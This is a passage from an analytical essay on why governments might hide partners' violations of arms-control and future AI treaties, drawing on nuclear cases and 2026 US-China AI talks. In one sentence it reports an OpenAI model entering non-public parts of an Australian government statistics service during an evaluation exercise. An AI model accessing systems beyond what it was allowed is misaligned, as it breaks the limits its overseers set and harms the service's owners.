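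Officials' fears at the time match both of Carnegie and Carson's mechanisms. They worried that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection and that Arab states might eventually build bombs, which fits the threat mechanism. In a planning paper, the State Department warned that a known Israeli bomb would make other technically capable countries more likely to build one and less likely to sign the NPT. That is closer to the pessimism mechanism, because many of those countries had nothing to fear from Israel.

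The Soviet Union might have welcomed the secrecy too. According to Fox News, American officials thought Moscow might "have an incentive not to know", because Arab governments would ask it to help them match Israel.

Nixon let Packard and Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official, question Rabin on 29 July, but would not let them use the jets as leverage. On 26 September he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone, and no record of what they agreed has surfaced. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test, declare or reveal a weapon, and that the White House stopped pressing. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT. The White House then ended the annual American visits to Israel's Dimona reactor without telling lower-level officials.

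The secret was never complete, and in July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that Washington assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. Officials had expected leaks but thought that enough remaining doubt might delay other countries' weapons by five to ten years. The State Department was still preserving that doubt in 1975, when it refused to tell Congress what American intelligence had concluded about Israel.

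It is less clear that the programme was irreversible, as the theory requires. Kissinger thought Washington had no way to make Israel destroy weapons it already had, but Laird and Packard thought pressure was worth trying. Burr and Cohen argue that Nixon left the United States without leverage by refusing to withhold the jets. Nixon may also have cared less about the treaty than the theory assumes. In February 1969 his White House forbade officials from planning to pressure other countries into joining it. Carnegie and Carson reply that his support grew over time, so initial indifference cannot explain why he kept the secret.

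### Brazil and South Korea

American officials did not expect Brazil to give up its nuclear programme. A 1983 intelligence estimate predicted that Brazil would resist any American effort to constrain the programme, which West Germany and China were helping. Washington publicised the programme anyway, because it saw little risk of a race. Argentina was the neighbour most likely to react, but it had been talking with Brazil about nuclear matters since 1967, and neither country believed the other intended to build a bomb. American pressure angered both and pushed them into closer nuclear cooperation. Brazil dismantled its programme in 1990 and later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

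The risk of a reaction was high in South Korea's case. When American officials discovered its weapons programme in 1975, they feared that Japan and North Korea would respond. But they also expected South Korea to yield, since the United States was its main trading partner and guaranteed its security. Washington threatened to withhold $225 million a year in military aid, made loans for nuclear power conditional on South Korea joining the NPT, and talked to potential suppliers. It also leaked the story to American newspapers, but avoided criticising its ally officially. South Korea suspended negotiations for a plant to extract plutonium in January 1976, and the whole weapons programme that December.

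Israel and South Korea both depended on American arms, but Washington was willing to withhold them only from South Korea. The model treats the amount of pressure the enforcer can apply as random, but in these two cases it was partly Washington's choice. A leader who wants to avoid a confrontation can therefore make a violation look harder to reverse than it is.

### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

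Alliance interests may explain some of the concealment just as well as fear of a race does. In July 1982 the Reagan administration sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to meet Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Walters reported in *US Embassy Pakistan Cable 10239 to State Department* (1982) that he confronted Zia with "incontrovertible evidence" about Pakistan's nuclear activities. Zia said he knew nothing of any weapons work. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that the visit was secret because publicity could have endangered American aid to Pakistan, a crucial partner in the covert war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

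That December, President Reagan told Zia in person that Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, break international safeguards or extract plutonium outside them, according to the National Security Archive. The Nuclear Museum reports that Reagan wrote in his diary that Zia had given his word that Pakistan was not building a bomb. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a later argument inside the administration over whether to enforce its "red lines". Officials worried that India might launch a preemptive attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities, which gave them a reason unrelated to Afghanistan to fear publicity.

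The timing of the eventual penalty favours the alliance explanation. According to Dawn, Washington cut off aid to Pakistan in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. India's possible reaction was still a serious worry then, but the United States no longer needed Pakistan's help in the war. Carnegie and Carson themselves call the Pakistani case overdetermined, meaning more than one cause would have been enough to produce the silence.

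They argue that alliances cannot explain the whole pattern, because Washington also hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies. India is the stronger example, because Washington favoured Iraq in its war with Iran during the 1980s.

Another problem is that four of the five countries whose nuclear programmes Washington hid (Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa) were outside the NPT at the time, so they were defying a norm rather than breaking a promise to other parties. Carnegie and Carson point out that membership does not predict what Washington did, since it hid the programme of Iraq, which had signed, and exposed those of Argentina, Brazil and Algeria, which had not. Still, Iraq is the only one of the five that was violating a treaty it had joined, as a partner violating an AI agreement would be.

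### Undoing a trained model

Applied to AI, the theory depends first on whether exposing a violation could reverse it. Exposure during a training run could, because the partner can still switch off the cluster and delete the unfinished model, and inspectors can watch the site. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme at a comparable stage, before it had built a weapon.

Once a model is trained, it is a file that the partner can copy to other sites. The partner can delete the copies it admits to having, but inspectors would struggle to show that no others exist. Its researchers would also remember which methods had worked.

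Some of the harm may still be reversible. Running a model for many users, or as a large team of AI agents, takes many chips, so closing the undeclared data centres would limit what the partner could do with its copies. The model would also lose value as permitted models caught up. But neither would help much if a few copies could do serious damage quickly.

The partner might instead promise not to exploit the model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines promises of this kind in a different setting, where the United States wants to assure rivals that it will not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two problems: breaking the promise may harm the country much less once AI has made it far stronger, and the leaders who made the promise may change their minds or lose office. Both problems would also apply to a violator that kept its model.

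The theory therefore predicts that a government will be more willing to accuse a partner early in a training run than after it ends. That could leave very little time, because at the chip performance assumed earlier, a site the size of Colossus 2 would pass the highest training limit in the draft agreements in about ten days. One draft treaty gives a suspect five days to explain, which would use up half of that time. A violator that understood this would have a reason to finish quickly, because each day of training brings it closer to the point where other governments prefer not to expose it.

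### Who would react, and how fast

Far fewer countries could match a secret training run than could have matched the Israeli bomb, because few have enough advanced chips. That makes fear of starting a race a weaker reason to stay silent about a violation. But those few countries could respond much faster. In 1969, a country that decided to match Israel faced years of work. A government whose companies already run large AI data centres could move chips from serving customers to training within weeks, and have its own undeclared run under way before diplomats had settled the original dispute.

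Pessimism about compliance could also spread to countries that train no frontier models of their own. One that hosts foreign data centres, for example, might stop checking its customers carefully if it learned that a major power was cheating. Agreements are probably most vulnerable to this in their first years, when few governments have a record of complying. By Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, governments should therefore be most tempted to conceal a partner's violations in those years, when monitoring is also weakest.

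The enforcer must also have information that others lack, as Washington did in the nuclear cases. With AI, commercial satellites and private researchers already track many large data centres, and a company may reveal its own violation by releasing a surprisingly capable model. A government can keep an intercepted order secret, but it cannot hide a huge new building by staying silent.

### When the enforcer is also the likeliest racer

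Carnegie and Carson's argument assumes that the enforcer would rather tolerate one violation than risk a second. That was plausible for the United States in 1969, since it had a large arsenal of its own and Israel was not its enemy. In a two-party agreement like Daley's, however, the government that discovers the violation is also the one most threatened by it, so staying silent would not hide the violation from the threatened government.

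A government might prefer to stay silent about a partner's violation if it thinks an open race would be worse. If it expects to lose 4 units when its partner cheats alone and 7 when both sides race openly, it would rather tolerate the cheating. If it expects to lose 9 from one-sided cheating, it would rather race, so fear of a race gives it no reason to hide the violation. The first case is easier to imagine when the government has a comfortable lead or the illicit training run is small.

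The people reacting to an accusation would mostly be in the accuser's own country. AI companies would ask why they should obey limits that their foreign rivals ignore. Legislators might vote to leave the agreement, and allies with AI industries might demand the same freedom as the violator. A president who believed the agreement was still worth having could hide the breach to keep his own country from racing. The State Department's refusal to answer Congress in 1975 is a partial precedent, although officials then were worried mainly about reactions abroad.

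The theory better fits an agreement with many members, especially when the violator is the enforcer's ally. The United States might hide an ally's secret training run from China because it did not feel threatened by the run but feared how China would react. China could do the same for an ally of its own.

### If a small lead could be decisive

The argument for silence assumes that a government can tolerate the violation, which may be false if AI systems can speed up AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a process in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The owner of an AI researcher that worked at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress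 at the earlier pace. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with a large enough lead might gain a "strategic monopoly", leaving its rivals at its mercy, and might keep this advantage for years or indefinitely.

Under these conditions, silence could be more dangerous than an accusation because it gives the violator time. Suppose a government rates the harm from an open race at 10 and the harm from a rival's lasting dominance at 200. Even if an accusation were certain to start a race, it would be worth making if it reduced the chance of that dominance by more than 5 percentage points. Early in the run, exposure might reduce that chance by getting the partner to stop. After the partner has copied the model, exposure helps mainly by letting the accuser's own developers catch up, which starts the race that silence was supposed to prevent.

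Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that agreed restraint would last. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. If they are right, a government that hides a partner's violation is protecting an agreement that is already failing.

But a decisive lead may not be possible. Patell and Guest point out that a state would have to be confident that its AI could reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. They add that even without such a lead, the fear of one could drive a rival to preventive attack, though researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. An accusation could spread that fear. If the government's loss from war would also be 200, an accusation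 that raised the chance of war by 5 percentage points would cancel the benefit in the example.

Governments that signed an agreement like Daley's would probably not have expected a small lead to last. AI progress could change a government's mind while the agreement is in force, and that government would then have more reason both to act on a partner's violation and to commit one itself.

### Responding without a public accusation

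A government that finds both silence and accusation too dangerous can instead take its evidence to an international body that keeps secrets. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson argue that governments often want to report violations but hold back to protect their intelligence sources, and find that governments shared more with the International Atomic Energy Agency once it could protect their information better. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to commercial secrets and to other fields, including trade. The joint secretariat in Daley's agreement could use confidential evidence to request access to a site and have the run stopped before companies and legislators heard about it. But the suspect's officials at the secretariat might learn what the accuser knew.

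The government could also match the violation quietly by authorising an undeclared run of its own. This would limit the partner's lead without provoking a public argument, but it would also be the kind of reactive violation that staying silent was meant to prevent. The government could then not accuse its partner without risking exposure itself, and both sides might keep praising the agreement while violating it.

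Sabotage is the most aggressive of these responses. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence in which any state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. They think the major powers are already in this position, with or without a treaty. Covert sabotage would let a government stop a dangerous training run without proving its case to anyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect some forms of it to cause little diplomatic damage.

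But secrecy makes sabotage less useful as a deterrent. If the partner mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault, it learns nothing about the penalty for cheating and may start again. If it recognises the attack, it may think a wider one has begun. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each side must know the other is ready to act, and they recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance. They also want inspections or other forms of transparency, so that states do not attack data centres that only run ordinary consumer services. A government acting alone on ambiguous evidence could attack one of these by mistake, and nobody outside would have had a chance to check its reasoning. Sabotage also has to come as early as an accusation would, because damaging the data centre that trained a model will not remove copies the partner has already made elsewhere.

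## Leaders who have staked their reputation on an AI deal

Retaliation, lost trade and an open race would harm the accusing country as a whole. An accusation can also harm the leader who negotiated the agreement or told voters it would keep them safe. That leader may stay silent even when the country would gain from speaking up.

### What an accusation costs a leader

A leader who announces a serious violation admits that the agreement has not worked as promised. Politicians who opposed it can say they were right and quote the leader's speeches. Other talks with the same partner may stall, including ones where the leader has promised results. The evidence may also arrive at a bad time, such as a few weeks before an election or summit.

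The country shares some of these losses, since exporters suffer along with the president when trade talks collapse. But an election defeat that only changes the country's government may end the leader's career.

In the earlier example, with *G* at 10, *F* at 6 and *K* at 4, an accusation serves the country once the government is more than 62.5% confident. If making the accusation would lose the leader another 3 personally, the leader's own threshold is (6 + 7) / (10 + 6), or about 81%. Between those two levels of confidence, the leader has reason to withhold an accusation that would benefit the country.

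A leader may also undervalue *G*, because much of the benefit of stopping a violation comes after the leader leaves office. If this leader counted only 6 of the 10 units, the threshold would rise above 100%, so no evidence would be enough.

Silence is also risky for the leader personally, because the public may find out. Suppose that a real violation has a 30% chance of leaking while the leader is in office, and that the leader would lose 20 in the resulting scandal. Silence about a real violation then has an expected loss of 6, which has the same effect on the decision as adding 6 to *G*. With *G* back at its full value of 10, the leader's threshold falls from 81% to about 59%, slightly below the country's. Leaders therefore have the most reason to hide violations that few people know about and that are unlikely to surface soon.

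### Self-protection or honest judgment

A leader may overlook a breach out of a sincere belief that the agreement helps the country more than the breach harms it. An agreement that gives warning of dozens of large training runs could be worth keeping even if the partner hid one. Outsiders could not tell from the leader's silence whether the motive was that belief or a wish to protect the leader's reputation. The leader may not be sure either, since people who have spent years on a deal tend to believe in it.

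A leader's behaviour can suggest whether they are overlooking a violation in the national interest or to protect their reputation. A leader weighing the national interest can brief a few legislators in confidence, including opponents of the deal, and can prepare defences against whatever the partner has gained. Leaders protecting their reputation have most to fear from those legislators. Timing can also suggest a motive. If a government drops its doubts about the evidence the week after an election, the election probably influenced those doubts.

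A third clue is whether analysts may write down what they think. Officials can honestly decide to tolerate a breach without pretending there was none. But written findings can leak, and a leak could wreck a negotiation that serves the country, so a ban on writing them down may have an innocent explanation. Americans argued about this in the 1970s.

### Kissinger and the SALT agreements

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had negotiated much of both. The agreements were central to détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

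In December 1975 Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral who had headed the US Navy, told a House committee that Kissinger had withheld evidence of Soviet violations from other senior officials. In *Arms Control*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute, Schneider cites a Senate Intelligence Committee finding that Kissinger "wanted to avoid any written judgment" that Moscow had violated the SALT agreements. Schneider argues that Washington became complicit in concealing Soviet cheating.

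Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had a motive because he was trying to complete a second SALT treaty, which President Ford and Brezhnev had outlined in November 1974. Ford also faced an election in 1976, and a written finding of Soviet cheating would have helped Ronald Reagan, who was challenging him for the Republican nomination partly by attacking détente.

Kissinger denied the charge at a press conference that same month. Officials acknowledged restricting some sensitive reports to a small group, but said they did so to let analysts check ambiguous evidence before it spread and leaked.

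The evidence was sometimes ambiguous. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have violated the freeze on launchers if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were hardened launch-control posts, and the United States eventually accepted this. A written finding of a violation in 1973 could have committed the US government to a false accusation.

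Washington also raised several concerns in the secret US-Soviet commission for compliance disputes. One was that the Soviet Union might be testing an air-defence radar in a way the ABM Treaty forbade. The activity stopped soon after the Americans complained. In 1978 the Carter administration told Congress that all the questions Washington had raised were settled, because either the activity had ended or new information had removed the concern.

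That report is reassuring, but Carter had a stake in its conclusion. Although he belonged to the other party, he was negotiating the second SALT treaty and needed the Senate to trust Moscow's compliance record.

The case against Kissinger is stronger on procedure than on substance. It is normal to let only senior officials call something a violation, but discouraging any written judgment goes further, because it leaves Congress and later governments with less to check. That practice does not show that Kissinger hid a violation large enough to matter, and the private complaints suggest that his government was not simply ignoring the problem.

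### Russia's forbidden cruise missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. Schneider writes that Russia first tested the missile in 2007 and had deployed it by 2009.

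Critics suspected that President Obama delayed the finding to protect his plans for further agreements. In April 2010 Obama had signed New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and in June 2013 he proposed cutting them by up to another third. A former Pentagon official argued in The Washington Times (2013), a year before the finding, that the administration seemed to be doing nothing about Russian violations, possibly because it saw them as an obstacle to its arms-control agenda. The Senate was considering New START in 2010, and the same writer noted that the State Department's compliance report that year mentioned new issues without identifying them.

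Administration officials gave the *New York Times* a different chronology in January 2014. They said that the tests had begun as early as 2008, but that the administration had not clearly recognised a compliance problem until the end of 2011. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, raised the problem with Moscow in May 2013, two months before the op-ed appeared. The administration had therefore already begun to protest in private when the critic accused it of inaction.

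Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 why the missile had been hard to identify. The treaty allowed some cruise missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from fixed launchers on land. Russia tested this one from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher at less than 500 km. Each test could pass as legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. Coats's explanation is more credible because he worked for President Trump, who was preparing to leave the treaty and had no wish to protect Obama's record.

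Some early warnings were about other weapons. The 2013 op-ed focused on the R-500 cruise missile and the Rubezh, a ballistic missile that Russia classed as intercontinental. It mentioned reports of a second forbidden cruise missile only in passing. In 2017 the State Department said that the missile in its finding was neither the R-500 nor the Rubezh. That year, officials also said publicly for the first time that Russia had deployed the missile, eight years after the date Schneider gave.

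By the officials' account, politics might explain a delay of about two and a half years, from the end of 2011 to July 2014. Obama's re-election campaign fell within that period, and Gottemoeller protested six months after the vote. This timing fits the critics' charge but doesn't prove it. Washington announced its finding publicly four months after Russia annexed Crimea, when it had much less of a relationship with Moscow to protect.

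Senators who learned of a Russian violation of the INF Treaty might have rejected Obama's next treaty. The violation would not have discredited his own work directly, because he had not negotiated the INF Treaty.

Schneider himself thinks presidents avoid confronting Moscow because compliance matters less to them than their other interests with Russia. He accuses both Bush administrations of failing to act on Russian violations of the biological weapons ban, and the Clinton administration of playing down violations of the ABM Treaty. Both agreements dated from 1972, and none of those three presidents had negotiated them. If he is right, a leader can overlook a violation without having staked their reputation on the agreement.

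### Leaders who did accuse

Reagan is a counterexample, because he published Soviet violations while negotiating with Moscow. His administration sent Congress reports on these violations in January 1984, February 1985 and December 1985. The second came a few weeks before arms talks opened in Geneva, and the third came a month after Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev. According to The Washington Times, the third report listed violations of the ABM Treaty, the interim SALT agreement, the 1963 test ban and the bans on chemical and biological weapons, among others. Schneider quotes a 1985 directive in which Reagan wrote that "all deliberate Soviet violations are equally important".

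Reagan raised Soviet compliance with Gorbachev in person and later stopped observing the SALT limits. The two leaders still signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Leaders who stay silent to protect a negotiation may therefore overestimate the damage an accusation would do.

One of the disputes was about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, demanded for more than six years that Moscow dismantle the radar, although America's allies doubted that the violation was serious. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares the case with violations by interwar Germany, Iraq and North Korea, and finds that it was the only one of the four in which pressure restored compliance peacefully.

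Koch and colleagues add that Moscow might have held out longer if Gorbachev had not come to power. Gorbachev had not started the radar project, so he could give it up without admitting his own mistake. A change of leader can make a violation easier to admit as well as to expose.

Reagan is a weaker counterexample than he first appears, because earlier presidents had made the agreements in his reports. He had campaigned against the second SALT treaty, and evidence of Soviet cheating supported his case for more military spending. Such a leader gains privately from making an accusation. If that gain is worth 3 in the example above, *K* falls from 4 to 1 and the threshold falls from 62.5% to about 44%. The leader would then accuse on evidence too weak to justify it from the country's point of view.

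A new government may expose violations that its predecessor hid, but it may also exaggerate a breach or abandon an agreement that the partner is observing. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement that Obama had made with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

Agreements that leaders made themselves provide a better test. In 1994 the Clinton administration signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. Koch and colleagues observe that Washington moved from threats to inducements after the signing, which fits the mechanism. But in August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a large underground site that might be part of a secret nuclear programme.

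Clinton could not easily play down the suspicion, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for the fuel oil. His administration demanded access to the site, and an American team that visited in May 1999 found only unfinished tunnels. Clinton was defending his deal by pressing the issue, since the deal would have lost support if Congress had thought he was ignoring possible cheating. He also framed the complaint as a request for access, so he did not have to declare that the agreement had failed. However, he pressed the issue after the leak, and nobody can know how hard he would have pressed without it.

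In October 2002 George W. Bush's officials confronted North Korea about a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the Agreed Framework soon collapsed. Bush had long been sceptical of his predecessor's agreement, but even his administration did not make the discovery public until 16 October, almost two weeks after the confrontation began and a few days after Congress had voted to authorise war with Iraq.

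| Case | Whose agreement was it? | What else was pending? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet compliance with SALT, 1975 | Negotiated by Kissinger | A second SALT treaty and an election | Restricted intelligence, private complaints |
| Soviet violations, 1984–87 | Earlier presidents' | Arms talks | Public reports, end of SALT observance |
| North Korean tunnels, 1998–99 | Clinton's | Congressional funding | Demand for access, after a leak |
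| North Korean enrichment, 2002 | Clinton's, inherited by Bush | A vote on war with Iraq | Confrontation, then a public charge |
| Russian cruise missile, 2011–14 | Reagan's, inherited by Obama | An election and hopes of further cuts | Private protest, then a public finding |

These cases fit a modest version of the mechanism. The two most outspoken leaders, Reagan and George W. Bush, were dealing with agreements they had inherited and disliked. Obama had also inherited the INF Treaty, but he wanted more agreements and moved slowly. However, these well-known disputes are not a representative sample, and they exclude any violation that a leader successfully hid.

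### The AI diplomacy of 2026

American and Chinese leaders have begun to stake some of their prestige on AI agreements. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip export controls out of the proposal. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue during the same round of trade consultations.

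Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

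By late October, the US and China were reportedly discussing whether AI cooperation could be a "deliverable", a result for their leaders to announce when they met in Shenzhen the following month (The Star, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). Looking for a result to announce can give leaders a stake in an agreement before officials have settled what it requires.

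The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced few details. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account described no specific safety mechanism.

The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Washington later found that China had let an AI system launch an attack on its own, Trump would have to explain why his administration had called the agreement a major achievement. But neither government has described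 how it would check the other's conduct.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later the governments had still not given a date. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, described the round as due that month. As of 5 December there was no public report that it had happened, though officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but at a leaders' meeting that was separate from the planned dialogue.

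Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In a statement published by his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Compact is still only a plan, but if countries sign it, Burnham will have a personal interest in its success, and a serious breach in its first year would be especially awkward for him to announce.

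None of these arrangements limits AI capabilities or training, so no government could be hiding a violation of such a limit, but they show what leaders might later have to lose.

### A first obligation to break

The incident channel could produce the first rule that a partner might violate. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to the same article, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The published terms do not show whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an event.

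华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what China and the US should discuss in November, proposes filling these gaps. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do when a country fails to report.

Under such rules, a government that learned through its own intelligence of an unreported Chinese or American incident would have to decide whether to complain. The breach might be minor compared with a secret training run, which would make it more tempting to overlook. Both sides would still judge how seriously to take the agreement partly by how the government responded.

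### Which leaders, and when

By this reasoning, leaders are most likely to stay silent about violations if they negotiated the agreement personally, have few other achievements to point to, and soon face an election, a ratification vote or a summit. Silence is less likely from leaders who inherited the agreement, have just won an election, or know that opponents already have the evidence. A leader who opposed the agreement from the start may be too quick to accuse the partner of violations.

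As of late 2026, Trump rejects global rules on AI, so a Chinese breach of such rules would hardly embarrass him. But he has staked more on his relationship with Xi and on the trade truce, and Bessent has spoken for Washington on both AI and trade. An accusation about AI could therefore threaten negotiations that matter more to Trump than the AI agreement.

Summits also make it easy to postpone an accusation. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet in Miami in mid-December. After the Washington visit, the next meeting was never more than about eight weeks away, so at almost any time in the autumn, officials could have put off an accusation to avoid spoiling a summit. A delay of less than eight weeks could be long enough for a partner to finish a large covert training run.

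A change of government would usually come too late to help. The next American presidential term begins in January 2029, more than two years after the Shenzhen summit. A new president could reveal a covert training run that took place in 2027, but by then the partner would have had the model for a year or more.

The prediction is less clear for China. Xi faces no competitive election and his government controls the press, so opponents would find it hard to use a failed agreement against him. Press control also makes a leak less likely, so staying silent about a violation is less risky. He may still care how senior Communist Party officials judge him before the party congress in 2027.

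Governments could make disclosure of violations routine so that it does less damage to the leader's reputation. Reagan sent his first noncompliance report in response to a request from Congress. A law that required a compliance report on fixed dates would make publication less of a personal choice. A president could still edit the report, as the White House did in 1995 with the report on Chinese missiles, so legislators would also need access to the intelligence agencies' own conclusions.

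Koch and colleagues recommend that, before signing an agreement, a government identify the most likely violations and decide how to respond to them. They concede that leaders may not want to be seen preparing for a partner to cheat. But if a leader says at the signing ceremony that some violations are likely and that the agreement includes ways to deal with them, the leader can announce a violation later without appearing to have been fooled.

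## How the five pressures combine and what they do to deterrence

A government rarely faces only one of these pressures. In the ring magnet case, U.S. officials doubted that China's leaders had approved the sale, and exporters were warning them about lost business. In the M-11 missile case, their photographs showed closed crates, and they had a satellite trade to protect. Several pressures together can silence a government even when no single one would, because some weaken the accusation and others raise the confidence the government needs before making it.

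### Doubt and cost together

Suppose analysts think there is a 77% chance that a forbidden training run took place and, if it did, a 60% chance that the partner's government was behind it. Their confidence that the government broke the agreement is then 0.77 × 0.60, or about 46%. These inputs are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source.

With *G* at 10, *F* at 6 and no loss from the act of accusing, the accusation threshold is 37.5%, so the government should accuse. If accusing brings a loss of 3, the threshold rises to 56%.

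| Confidence in a state violation | *K* = 0, threshold 37.5% | *K* = 3, threshold 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 77%, if the run counts as the state's act | Accuse | Accuse |
| 46%, if the state may not have been behind it | Accuse | Stay silent |

Doubt about responsibility and the cost of speaking up together keep the government silent, though neither would be enough alone. At 77% confidence, the government would speak up at any cost up to about 6.3, but at 46% it would do so only up to about 1.4.

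The cost of 3 might consist of 1 for lost trade, 1 for the risk of a race and 1 for the leader's embarrassment. Any one of these alone would put the threshold at about 44%, and the government would still accuse its partner, but any two would raise the threshold to 50%, and the government would stay silent. An adviser who raised one of these concerns could truthfully say that it was too small to decide the matter alone, and a later inquiry would struggle to identify the person or motive responsible for the silence.

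By the same arithmetic, drafters do not have to remove every pressure. A clause making states answerable for their companies' runs would restore the 77%. Small opening penalties that brought *K* below 1.4 would also be enough, provided they did not reduce *G* much.

The calculation treats the 77% as fixed, but officials who want to avoid the consequences of an accusation could choose a more innocent reading of the evidence, such as the 25% in the cooling-tower example. Confidence in a state violation would then be only 15%, too low for an accusation even if accusing had no downside.

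With 77% confidence that the run took place, the government would still be sure enough to penalise the company alone. It may therefore be most likely to penalise the company and not charge the state, even if the state ordered the run.

### From detection to deterrence

A government thinking of cheating has to estimate how likely its partner is to detect the violation, how likely the partner is to accuse it if it does, and how likely a real response is to follow the accusation. The chance that cheating leads to a real response is the product of the three. If they are 80%, 30% and 50%, that chance is 12%.

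Better monitoring does little to change this. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% raises the product to about 14%, and perfect detection would raise it only to 15%. Doubling the chance of an accusation from 30% to 60%, with detection still at 80%, raises it to 24%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws a related distinction between verification, which provides information about other parties, and enforcement, which makes defection less attractive.

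Whether 12% or 24% is enough to deter a violator depends on what it stands to gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In an illustrative example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if it complies, before monitoring costs, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if it cheats but its rival finds out in time and restarts its own development. Cheating is no longer better than complying once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%.

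That standard is harder to meet than it looks, because the model assumes that a timely discovery always brings a response. If a response followed only 12% of violations, cheating would be worth about 2.9 on Gan's payoffs, more than compliance. At 24%, it would still be worth about 2.7. With detection at 80% and response at 50%, the partner would have to make an accusation in about 80% of the cases it detected to meet the standard.

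Gan also works out when a response is credible. The injured country restarts development only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and risk of racing. In the example, the recovered position is worth 1.2 and the added cost and risk total 0.8. The model doesn't include lost trade or damage to leaders' reputations. If these added another 0.5, restarting would no longer be worthwhile, and a violator that knew this would have no reason to fear discovery.

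Slow responses weaken deterrence too. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but fewer than six if it started after two years. In the example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months if a response can begin as soon as a violation comes to light, but for only 10.9 months if it takes two months to begin. Gan attributes the delay to restarting development, but waiting two months for a summit to pass would have the same effect if both sides expected it.

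### What a violator can learn from silence

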